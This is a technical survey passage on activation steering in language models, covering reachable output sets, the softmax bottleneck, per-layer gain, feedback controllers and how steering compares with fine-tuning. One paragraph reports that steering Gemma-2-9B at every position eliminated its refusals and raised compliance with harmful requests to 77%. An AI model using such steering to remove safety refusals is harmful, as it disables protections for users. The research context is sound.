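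For networks without these additions, it can be hard to determine whether a particular one is surjective. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that for two-layer ReLU networks with one output, this question is as hard as an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves every case of such problems efficiently. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that with more layers, the question is NP-hard even for networks with only two inputs. Transformers with pre-layer normalization don't need to be checked because they are always surjective.

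### From one block to any layer

If two functions are surjective, so is their composition. Both halves of a block are surjective, so the whole block is, and so is any stack of blocks.

To apply this to an intervention at the final position, we have to deal with attention, which also reads the earlier positions. In a frozen context those positions contribute constants. What attention adds is then a continuous function, limited in length, of the final position's own vector, and the theorem applies. The nested reachable sets from the previous section are therefore all equal:

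$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \mathcal{R}_1 = \cdots = \mathcal{R}_L$$

The depth of an intervention does not by itself limit which next-token distributions a researcher can produce. If they can set the final position's state freely at any one layer, they can produce every final state at that position, and so every next-token distribution they could produce by writing directly into the last layer.

This conclusion assumes that the researcher can use a vector of any size, controls every number in it, and needs only one token from a frozen context. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice. Even if they all hold, it follows only that a suitable vector exists.

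There is a limit to how long the added vector has to be. Jiang and Haghtalab show that a whole stack of blocks can move the state at a position by at most some finite distance $c$. The original state at layer $\ell$ is therefore within $c$ of the final state it leads to, and the state the researcher needs at that layer is within $c$ of the target. So the vector is never longer than the desired shift in the final state plus $2c$. In the two-number model, by contrast, the vector grew without limit as the matrix entry approached zero.

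But $c$ is a worst case, and the theorem guarantees only that it is finite, so it could be many times the usual length of the stream. Jiang and Haghtalab expect some outputs to require very large or highly unusual inputs, since training tends to produce weight matrices that severely shrink some directions.

Allowing vectors of unlimited size also makes a crude method possible. Suppose the remaining blocks can add at most a vector of length 100, and the researcher overwrites the state with a vector of length 10,000. The blocks can then change its direction by less than one degree. Final normalization discards the length, so the prediction is nearly the same as if the researcher had written that direction into the last layer. This works from any depth, but only by making the rest of the model's computation negligible.

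**Control of the vector.** Varying the strength $\alpha$ of a fixed steering vector produces only a curve of final states, which cannot fill a space of thousands of dimensions. Increasing the strength does not help much, because the added direction eventually outweighs everything else and the prediction approaches a distribution that no longer depends on the prompt.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes how the steering strength $\alpha$ affects token probabilities in a simplified model where each concept is a set of tokens. As $\alpha$ increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. Most tokens in the target concept follow the same pattern, although they peak later than the others, and steering past that point lowers their probability. At very large strengths, nearly all the probability goes to the few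 tokens that the steering vector favors most. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

To produce longer text, a researcher may have to intervene again at every new token. Jiang and Haghtalab prove a similar result for a transformer that controls a robot and receives a new observation before each action. Almost any sequence of actions is possible, because each observation can be chosen to produce the next action regardless of what came before. A researcher who resets the state at each new position can control a language model's tokens in the same way.

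A single intervention before generation starts has no such guarantee. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a transformer whose output vector becomes its next input. Whatever the prompt vectors, the second output is always within $c$ of the first, so the transformer cannot produce two outputs farther apart than that. This does not directly limit the text a language model can produce, because a language model feeds back the embedding of the token it chose rather than its output vector.

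Depth matters in principle if the researcher can alter one or more earlier positions but not the final one. The final position's state at layer $\ell$ is then unchanged, and the later blocks can move it only a limited distance, so the reachable final states lie in a ball around it. The bound on the ball's radius shrinks with every block that has already run and reaches zero at the top layer. Whether the ball is small enough to exclude any particular token depends on the model.

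Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but does not give its location. Jiang and Haghtalab used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector in the direction that most reduces the error, to search for suitable inputs to GPT-2. They worked on one position at a time, starting from a vector of zeros and taking 200 steps to bring the model's final state close to the one they wanted.

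Their targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words up to 50 words long. The search succeeded for all 45 and took about ten seconds per token on one A100 GPU. The researchers inserted the vectors at the embedding, below every block, which is the intervention point farthest from the output. However, they could freely choose one vector for every output token, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. The vectors also need not match any token in the vocabulary, so the result does not show that a typed prompt could do the same.

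### A limit that every layer shares

The final normalization and the unembedding matrix come after every block, so they restrict the output no matter where the researcher intervened.

Olmo 3 8B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Describing an arbitrary probability distribution over the vocabulary takes 100,351 numbers, since the last probability follows from the others. Normalization fixes the length of the final state, which leaves it at most 4,095 degrees of freedom. The reachable distributions therefore form a surface with at most 4,095 dimensions in a space of 100,351, and a distribution picked at random from the whole space has zero probability of being on that surface.

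*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the shape of this surface. Normalization puts the state on a sphere, and the unembedding matrix stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid in the space of logits. The constant $\varepsilon$ moves the points slightly inside the ellipsoid. Each model has its own ellipsoid, so someone with a full list of output probabilities can identify the model that produced them.

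Because the ellipsoid has a finite size, the model cannot become arbitrarily certain. Let $w_i$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $i$, $d$ the number of entries in the state, and $\gamma$ the learned scale factors that normalization applies to them. For RMS normalization without a bias, the gap between two logits satisfies

$$z_i - z_j \;\leq\; \sqrt{d}\,\lVert \gamma \odot (w_i - w_j)\rVert$$

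where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the right-hand side is 20 for some pair of tokens, no intervention on the stream can make the first more than about 485 million times as likely as the second.

A suitable token can rank first, but its probability has a ceiling below 1 because the final normalization cancels any extra length in the final state. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that lengthening this state in the right direction can bring the token's probability arbitrarily close to 1, but their formula omits the normalization.

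The restriction from having fewer numbers in the state than tokens in the vocabulary is called the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns logits into probabilities. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) expressed it in terms of rank. Stacking the logits for many prompts as rows gives a matrix whose rank is at most the width of the stream. Converting the logits to log-probabilities can raise the rank by at most one. If the matrix of a language's true log-probabilities has a higher rank than that, the model must get some of the distributions wrong.

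The bottleneck also rules out most ways of ordering the vocabulary from most to least likely. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with seven tokens and a state of three numbers, where a random matrix could produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orderings. For a model the size of Olmo 3 8B, a bound cited in the paper implies that the number of reachable orderings has at most roughly 41,000 digits, while the total number of orderings has about 458,000.

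Almost all of this loss concerns tokens far down the list. Finlayson and colleagues took one ranking from the base version of Olmo 3 8B and tested whether any final state could reproduce it in the version trained to follow instructions. A final state could reproduce the order of the first 2,480 tokens, but none could also fit the next one. The two versions are closely related, which makes agreement easier. In a similar test with a small model's rankings and an unrelated random matrix, the match failed before the hundredth token.

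The probabilities of the most likely tokens can also be set fairly freely. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a rather large number of the top tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a state of two numbers is enough to give the most likely token the right probability. That proof chooses the output matrix to suit the task, however, while someone intervening on activations has to use the model's existing matrix.

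Real text does not seem to need the missing distributions either. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared models with the frequencies of next tokens in actual text. The best approximation of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, came much closer to those frequencies than even the largest models tested. The models' errors on that sample must therefore come mostly from something other than the bottleneck. (The approximation was free to choose its own output matrix, so a trained matrix might not fit as well.)

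### Tokens that can never rank first

The bottleneck can, in theory, prevent a token from ever being the most likely one. Take a state of two numbers and four tokens with these rows in the unembedding matrix:

| Token | Row | Logit for the state (1, 1) | Logit for the state (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | −3 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | −3 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 |

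D's row is the average of the other three, so D's logit is always the average of theirs. Since an average cannot exceed its largest term, D can never have the highest logit on its own, and its probability never rises above one quarter. Likewise, no intervention at any layer can put a token alone in first place if its row lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The model may still produce such a token when it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

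Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that can never be the top prediction, whatever the final hidden state. They found none in the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, but found some in 13 of the 143 translation models. All 13 came from the same group of 32 models, which have hidden states of 512 numbers. The tokens were mostly single characters and garbled text. Only two were recognizable pieces of words, and both were rare alternatives to more common ways of splitting the same text.

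Wider models should have even fewer, because in a space with many dimensions, nearly every point in a random collection is a corner of the convex hull rather than inside it. For a vocabulary of 10,000, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens in a random matrix once the state has more than about 30 numbers. Trained matrices are not random, as the 13 translation models show, so this gives reason to expect few such tokens but doesn't prove there are none. Anyone with the weights can check a particular token by linear programming, which finds a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows that such tokens can be found without the weights, using only the outputs that a company's model returns to its customers.

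## How strongly a change at each layer moves the output

Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem guarantees that some vector at any layer will produce a given final state, but that vector may have to be much longer than the residual stream vector. A researcher who can only make small changes therefore needs to know the gain at each layer, which is how far the output moves per unit of change there. Where the gain is low, the same behavior takes a longer vector, which is more likely to disturb everything else the model does.

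### Gain along a prompt's trajectory

A prompt's trajectory is the sequence of states $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_L$ at the final position as the prompt passes through the model. The Jacobian of block $\ell$ is the matrix $A_\ell$ that approximates the block near this trajectory. The Jacobians differ between prompts because the trajectories do.

Suppose the output is a single number, and the researcher adds a small multiple of a unit vector $v_\ell$ after block $\ell$. The gain is then the product of $C$, now a single row, with the Jacobians of the later blocks and $v_\ell$:

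$$g_\ell = C\,A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_{\ell+1}\,v_\ell$$

A push of size 0.1 then moves the output by about $0.1\,g_\ell$.

An earlier layer has more matrices in this product, but that alone doesn't make the gain larger or smaller. In the two-number model from the section on reachable sets, moving the injection of $(0, 1)$ from the earliest point to the last lowers its gain on the first number from 1.1 to 1 to 0, but raises its gain on the second from 0.01 to 0.1 to 1.

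### Predicted and measured gains in GPT-2

Nettasinghe and Joseph tested whether a simplified version of this formula predicts the gains of real models. They used three sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and ten sets of labeled texts, such as toxic and harmless comments or ironic and literal tweets. The steering direction at each layer was the difference between the average states of the two classes, scaled to length 1. The output was a concept score, the component of the final state along the last layer's steering direction. They held every position except the final one fixed (the frozen context).

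A full Jacobian of GPT-2-large has 1,280 rows and columns. Nettasinghe and Joseph kept only 32 directions per layer: the steering direction and 31 others into which a push along it tends to spread in later blocks. They computed the 32-by-32 matrices for each prompt and averaged the predicted gains. Then they measured the real gains on different prompts by adding $0.1\,v_\ell$ in one run of the full model, subtracting it in another, and dividing the difference between the average scores by 0.2.

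| Model | Numbers in the stream | Rank agreement | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Rank agreement is 1 when the prediction puts the layers in exactly the right order. The Pearson correlation also depends on the spacing between the layers' gains. Both rise with model size, even though 32 directions are a smaller share of a larger model's wider stream. But the trend is based on three models from one family, and it holds for the average over tasks, not for every task.

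The curves of gain against depth differ by task. In GPT-2-large, some rise almost steadily toward the last layers, others stay high from the middle onward, and a few go up and down. The best layer for one concept can therefore be a poor one for another in the same model. The 32-direction approximation reproduced both the steady curves and the uneven ones, which are a harder test because a steady rise is easy to guess.

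These gains are per unit of change, measured in absolute length. The residual stream's length usually grows with depth, so measuring the change as a percentage of that length would make late layers look stronger relative to early ones.

### Spreading a push over several layers

For small pushes, the effects at different layers add up. If the researcher adds $u_\ell v_\ell$ at each layer, the output moves by $\sum_\ell g_\ell u_\ell$, and the energy is $\sum_\ell u_\ell^2$. The cheapest way to move the output by $\Delta$ is to make each push proportional to the gain at its layer:

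$$u_\ell = \frac{\Delta\, g_\ell}{\sum_j g_j^2}, \qquad \text{energy} = \frac{\Delta^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}$$

In the two-number model, the gains at the three points are 1.1, 1 and 0. Shifting the first number by 1 takes the least energy, 0.45, when the pushes are about 0.50, 0.45 and 0. Equal pushes at all three points take an energy of 0.68, and a single push at the best point takes 0.83.

Nettasinghe and Joseph computed this schedule from the 32-direction approximation, then ran it in the full GPT-2-large, scaling it up until the concept score moved by the target amount. It used the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task and target. Pushing equally at all layers often took two to five times as much energy. Pushing only at the last layer frequently took ten times as much, and pushing at an early or randomly chosen layer often took even more.

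Part of the gap for single layers comes from using fewer injection points. GPT-2-large has 36 blocks, and if all 36 injection points had the same gain, using only one would take 36 times the energy of using them all, so a factor of ten is no evidence that the last layer is a bad place to intervene. The comparison with equal pushes is more informative, because equal pushes would be optimal if all the gains were equal. Nettasinghe and Joseph did not include a single push at the layer with the highest gain, which would have shown how much energy spreading the push saves over using only the best layer.

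The experiment also does not show how useful the schedule is for changing what a model writes. The pushes in the gain measurements had lengths between 0.01 and 0.5, the targets were shifts of at most 0.2 in the concept score, and nobody checked whether generated text became more or less toxic. The schedule is optimal only for the given steering directions, and a different direction at the same layer could have a higher gain.

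### Reusing the matrices for other prompts

Computing new Jacobians for every prompt and generated token would be slow in a large model. Skifstad and colleagues therefore measured how much a layer's Jacobian differs between prompts. They sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared the directions in which the block's output changes most. Their similarity score is 1 if these directions and their relative strengths match, and 0 if the directions have nothing in common.

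Prompts on unrelated subjects scored about 0.8 in early and late layers but less in the middle. Prompts about a single concept, clouds, scored around 0.5 in the middle layers. One set of matrices can therefore be used for many prompts, though less accurately in the middle layers, where researchers often steer. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, took their vector from layer 13 of 32.

Skifstad and colleagues use the matrices to build a feedback controller, which measures the current state and adjusts the push accordingly. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whether the model is already close to the desired behavior or far from it. Their controller first measures how strongly the state already shows the feature, as the component $v_\ell^\top h_\ell$ along the feature's direction. It then compares this with a target $\beta_\ell$ and adds

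$$u_\ell = (\beta_\ell - v_\ell^\top h_\ell)\,K_\ell v_\ell$$

The target is a chosen strength $\lambda$ times the distance between the average states with and without the feature, so it adapts to the scale of each layer. If the target is 10 and the current component is 4, the push is $6K_\ell v_\ell$. If the component is already 10, the push is zero.

The matrices $K_\ell$ come from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from 1960. It minimizes a weighted sum of the squared errors at all layers and the squared sizes of all pushes. The computation starts at the last layer and works backward, so $K_\ell$ accounts for how the later blocks will change a push at layer $\ell$. It needs to run only once, before the model generates any text.

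Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the controlled state can be from a reference trajectory, the average trajectory of prompts that show the desired behavior. Writing $\delta_\ell$ for the deviation at layer $\ell$,

$$\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert \;\leq\; \lVert\Phi_{\ell,1}\rVert\,\lVert\delta_1\rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell-1}\lVert\Phi_{\ell,i+1}\rVert\Big(\lVert r_i\rVert + \frac{\kappa_i}{2}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

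$\Phi_{\ell,i}$ is the product of the matrices $A - K$ from layer $i$ up to layer $\ell-1$, which describes how a deviation changes under control. The term $r_i$ is needed because an average of several trajectories is not itself a trajectory of the model. The constant $\kappa_i$ measures how strongly block $i$ curves away from its linear approximation. If the controlled system shrinks deviations quickly enough, errors from early layers fade before they reach the end of the network.

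In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. The bound isn't guaranteed to hold on a new prompt, because the values of $\kappa_i$ were the largest found in a sample and a new prompt could exceed them. On Japanese text and adversarial prompts, the bound became looser, although the actual deviation remained stable. The proof also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the reference, while the one used for steering responds only to the part along $v_\ell$.

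### Controllers without a model of the later blocks

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, had proposed a simpler controller. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a classifier that estimates from the state whether the text is toxic. The probe's estimate is $1/(1+e^{w^\top x})$ for a state $x$, where $w$ is a learned vector. When the estimate exceeds a threshold $p$, the controller adds the shortest vector that brings it down to $p$:

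$$\theta = \frac{\log(1/p - 1) - w^\top x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

For example, if $p$ is 0.1, $w$ has length 2, and the current estimate is 0.5, then $w^\top x$ is 0 and the push has length $\log(9)/2$, or about 1.1. Cheng and colleagues need no Jacobians because they solve the problem for each layer separately and drop the equations that link one layer to the next. This simplification may make the total push larger than necessary.

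The guarantee is exact, but it applies to the probe's estimate of toxicity, not to the actual toxicity of the text. When Cheng and colleagues scored the generated text with an independent classifier, lower thresholds reduced toxicity, but the share of toxic outputs stayed below $p$ only in Mistral-7B. The probe's scores correlated with the classifier's at 0.38 in Mistral-7B, 0.20 in Llama-3-8B and 0.06 in Pythia-6.9B. Skifstad and colleagues' bound has the same limitation because it applies only to the component of the state along a feature direction.

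Another approach corrects errors that persist from layer to layer. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, point out that ordinary steering is what engineers call proportional control: the push is a multiple of the current error, here the average difference between states with the desired behavior and states without it. They show that this error $e_\ell$ follows

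$$e_{\ell+1} = \bar{A}_\ell\,(e_\ell - u_\ell) + w_\ell$$

where $\bar{A}_\ell$ is an average Jacobian and the disturbance $w_\ell$ collects the differences between prompts.

Proportional control leaves some error. Suppose the error is one number, $\bar{A}$ is 1, the disturbance is always 0.1, and each push removes half the current error. The error then settles at 0.2, because each push removes 0.1 and the disturbance adds 0.1. Adding a multiple of the sum of past errors to the push solves this, because the sum can keep supplying a push of 0.1 after the current error has reached zero. This new term can cause overshoot, so Nguyen and colleagues add another that responds to how fast the error is changing. The combination is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the type found in most industrial equipment.

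The stability proof requires the average Jacobians to stay below a fixed size, the proportional term alone to shrink errors at every layer, and the integral term to be small enough not to undo this. Even then, the integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that a push can affect. Nguyen and colleagues' clearest demonstration uses a randomly initialized network with 150 layers, which gives the error many more layers to settle than Gemma-2-2B's 26.

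Their method computes the vectors in advance from average errors and adds the same ones in every run, so despite its name, it does not respond to the prompt at hand. Skifstad and colleagues criticize it for this. Cheng and colleagues' controller responds to the current state but does not account for the later blocks.

### Results on toxicity and truthfulness

Skifstad and colleagues had eight models continue 1,000 prompts, repeated the test five times, and measured the percentage of toxic continuations. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for a second language model to predict.

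| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, steered | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% | 0.04% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.18% | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% | 0.12% | 9.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.12% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26% | 0.14% | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.12% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.22% | 8.6 | 8.8 |
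| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 1.12% | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Toxicity fell in every model, by factors ranging from 5 in the largest to 110 in the smallest. The text of the paper gives a narrower range, from about 30 to over 50.

In their own tests, Nguyen and colleagues used PID steering to reduce toxicity about eightfold, from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B. Most of the reduction came from the proportional term, since steering without the integral and derivative terms reached 0.68% and 1.21%. When Skifstad and colleagues tried PID steering on Qwen-2.5-14B, it had no benefit. With it, 3.52% of continuations were toxic, compared with 3.26% without steering.

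Skifstad and colleagues compared their LQR controller, which uses the Jacobians, with a PID controller that measures the current state and aims for the same targets without using the Jacobians. At moderate values of $\lambda$, the PID controller removed more toxicity, but at high values it made the output of most models incoherent. The same $\lambda$ produces different amounts of steering in the two methods, so it is fairer to compare them at similar toxicity. On highly toxic prompts, the Jacobians helped in Qwen-2.5-14B but not in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen, both controllers reduced toxicity to zero, but 76% of word pairs in the output were distinct with LQR, against 67% with PID. In Gemma, PID reduced toxicity to 0.4% with 58% of word pairs distinct, against 1.0% and 56% for LQR.

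Skifstad and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Steering raised this score from 46% to 64% in Llama-3-8B and from 55% to 85% in Qwen-2.5-32B. The gains could be smaller on new questions, because the steering vectors came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the version used for testing.

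When the goal was to make Gemma-2-9B comply with harmful requests, intervening only at the final position eliminated refusals, but the model complied with only 14% of the requests and evaded the rest. Applying the same controller at every position raised compliance to 77%. A controller designed for a frozen context can therefore fail to produce behavior that depends on the earlier positions.

### Different vectors with the same effect

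When the output is one number, the row $C A_L\cdots A_{\ell+1}$ is its gradient at layer $\ell$, and a steering vector's gain is its dot product with that gradient. Adding a vector perpendicular to the gradient leaves the gain unchanged. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to the gradient, so many different steering vectors have the same first-order effect on a given score for a given prompt.

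So a steering vector that makes a model more formal need not be the direction the model uses to represent formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call this non-identifiability, because behavior alone cannot identify a unique vector. They also claim that many directions have no effect on any of the logits, which is stronger than the claim about a single score. They argue that if the Jacobian from the state to the logits has a rank below the width of the stream, it sends some directions, called its null space, to zero. Adding one of these directions to a steering vector does not change the logits to first order.

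The proof does not show that any direction lies in the Jacobian's null space for every prompt. The Jacobian and its null space depend on the prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath define two steering vectors as equivalent only if they produce the same output on every prompt. Equivalence therefore requires a direction that lies in all the null spaces.

In experiments on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, adding a random unit vector perpendicular to the steering vector hardly changed the scores for five traits, including formality and sentiment. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below 0.2, the usual limit for a negligible effect. But a vector of length 1 may just be too short to have much effect.

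In a further test, perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vectors did change the logits. In Qwen, the steering vectors moved the logits a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and the perpendicular vectors moved them 41 to 118. In Llama, the perpendicular vectors had 54% to 84% of the steering vectors' effect. Most of these directions are clearly not in the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also emphasize that adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. Geometry alone predicts this, because replacing a vector with a random one of equal length shifts the state by about 1.41 times that length, while adding a perpendicular vector of the same length shifts it by exactly that length. If all directions had equal gain, adding would change the logits 0.71 times as much as replacing, and the ratios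 in Qwen ranged from 0.67 to 0.73.

Another experiment compared the usual difference-of-means vector with one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. The two vectors often pointed in quite different directions, yet the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Both runs were steered, so the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect. Together the experiments support the modest version of non-identifiability, that different vectors can have similar effects on a trait, but they don't show that most of the stream has no influence on the output.

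One estimate puts the null space at 94% of the residual stream in Llama and 86% to 88% in Qwen. It is based on how activations vary across 200 prompts, which can reveal at most 200 directions of variation, even in a stream with thousands of dimensions. It also measures the directions in which activations normally vary, not the directions the later blocks respond to.

*FishBack* (2026) directly measures how the output responds to a change at each layer, by combining the Jacobian with a matrix that describes how changes in the logits affect the next-token probabilities. Fewer than 50 directions accounted for nearly all the effect at every layer. This can be true even if random vectors change the logits a lot, because most tokens have almost no probability and changes to their logits rarely matter.

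Many vectors have the same first-order effect on a score, and the shortest of them points along the gradient. If only a tenth of a steering vector's length lies in that direction, a vector along the gradient one tenth as long would have the same effect. To first order, the rest of the original vector doesn't affect the score, but it may change other things the model does.

### How large a push can be

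In the bound above, the error of the linear approximation at each block grows with the square of the deviation, so doubling a push doubles its predicted effect but quadruples the error. The length at which the approximation fails varies between layers and prompts because the constants $\kappa_i$ vary.

Normalization alone gives a rough scale for the error in the linear prediction. If a researcher adds a vector perpendicular to the stream just before the final normalization, the linear prediction overstates the effect by about 0.5% when the vector is a tenth as long as the stream, 12% when it is half as long, and 41% when it is equally long. If the researcher adds the vector earlier, attention and the MLPs also make the response nonlinear.

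Small changes can also be misleading. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* measures the response near the end of the model to a slight rotation of the state at layer 2.

This 2026 paper builds on earlier findings of activation plateaus, regions where the later blocks damp small changes. The damping is stronger when more blocks lie between the change and the output. The measured gain on a plateau is low, so a researcher who extrapolates from it will underestimate the effect of a larger change.

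*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that gradually moving the state after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's hardly changed the output at first, then changed it abruptly at the boundary of a stable region. These boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. This result and Nettasinghe and Joseph's finding that larger models are more nearly linear can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because Nettasinghe and Joseph's pushes were small enough to stay inside one region. A linear approximation can be accurate there without predicting a boundary farther out.

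Evidence from larger interventions is mixed. *FishBack* moved the state in 30 steps and found that keeping the Jacobian from the starting point gave better results than recomputing it at each step, because errors in the new estimates outweighed the benefit of updating them. The linear approximation therefore remained useful some distance from where it was computed. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probability of most target tokens eventually falls as steering gets stronger, which could not happen if the gain on a token's probability were constant.

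Steering at late layers can also fail abruptly. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering a model with 2 billion parameters at layer 24, close to the output, made the text incoherent at every strength tested. The paper attributes this to the length of the stream, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficient produced a change 2.5 times as long. But the change was no larger relative to the stream at layer 24 than at layer 22, so its length may not be the full explanation.

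A steering vector can also be unreliable at small strengths if the behavior has no single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines the difference within each pair of examples before these differences are averaged into a steering vector. Steering tends to work when the differences point in similar directions, so that their mean approximates each one well. If the directions vary widely, the mean fits few of the pairs, and accurate Jacobians would only predict more precisely how a poorly chosen vector propagates through the model.

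Steering more layers may give finer control than steering more strongly. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) steers by rescaling the keys, the vectors that attention uses to decide how much weight each position gets. The first small increases in the scaling factor changed the model's internal states sharply and further increases had little effect, while increasing the number of steered layers changed the states smoothly. The same pattern may not hold for ordinary steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream.

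## Altering activations compared with altering weights

Fine-tuning changes activations too, so steering can in principle copy any fine-tuned model. A researcher could run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtract the original's residual stream after the last block from the fine-tuned model's, and add the difference to the original run at that point. The two models would then make the same predictions, provided that fine-tuning left the final normalization and the unembedding matrix unchanged. But this requires a different vector for every token, and a fine-tuned model to compute the vectors from. Whether a simpler rule can supply them depends on the layer, the form of the intervention, and its site inside the block.

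### Constant vectors, adapters and weight updates

The simplest rule is ordinary steering with a constant vector. An adapter is a small trained function that computes what to add from the activation itself:

$$h \to h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

$W_1$ compresses the activation to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $W_2$ expands the result to full width. If $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged, the adapter is linear.

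A weight update replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta W$. For an input $z$, this changes the output by $\Delta W z$, which depends on the input. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, makes $\Delta W$ the product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, $\Delta W = b a^\top$ and the output changes by $(a^\top z)\,b$. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a steering vector $b$ whose strength depends on the input.

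Adding a constant vector $v$ to a linear layer's output at every position is the same as adding $v$ to the layer's bias. Weight updates that include biases can therefore do everything such a vector can, but most of them can't be reproduced by adding a constant vector. In practice, full fine-tuning is hard to undo, while a researcher can stop steering at any time. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) lists this reversibility among the criteria for comparing steering with fine-tuning and prompting.

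### Changes before and after the MLP

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare small activation changes with small weight changes in a gated MLP, the type used in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(a_g)\odot a_u, \qquad a_g = W_g h,\quad a_u = W_u h$$

$W_g$ and $W_u$ expand the input to a longer hidden vector, and $W_d$ brings it back to the width of the stream. If a researcher adds $\Delta h$ to the input, the output changes to first order by

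$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g)\odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

If they change the three matrices instead, it changes by

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + \phi(a_g)\odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\big]$$

The brackets have the same form, but the first expression has no term like $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, because a change to the input still passes through the old $W_d$. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering after the MLP can account for some fine-tuning updates that steering before it cannot.

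The brackets differ because fine-tuning can set $\Delta W_g$ and $\Delta W_u$ separately, while steering has a single $\Delta h$ for both. In Llama-3.1-8B, matching both terms exactly by steering would mean solving 28,672 equations with 4,096 unknowns.

Changing the MLP's input can sometimes make up for the missing term. To first order, the change in the MLP's output is a square matrix times $\Delta h$. If that matrix is invertible, choosing the right $\Delta h$ can produce any small output change for a given input, including $(\Delta W_d)\,m$. But the required $\Delta h$ differs between inputs and may be large, and a constant or a simple adapter before the MLP has no way to compute it.

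Even an adapter placed after the MLP may not receive enough information to reproduce a change to the MLP's weights. Suppose the hidden vector has two numbers and $W_d$ adds them, so that $(2, 3)$ and $(3, 2)$ both give 5. Raising the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the output in the first case and 0.3 in the second. An adapter that receives only the 5 must add the same amount in both cases.

### After the MLP or after the whole block

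Adding a constant vector to the MLP's output produces the same state as adding it to the block's whole sum.

Placing an adapter after the MLP differs from placing it after the block, because an adapter after the MLP receives only the MLP's output, while one after the block receives the whole residual stream. If the MLP always outputs zero, for example, an adapter right after it can only add a constant, but one after the block can still respond to what attention and earlier blocks have added to the stream.

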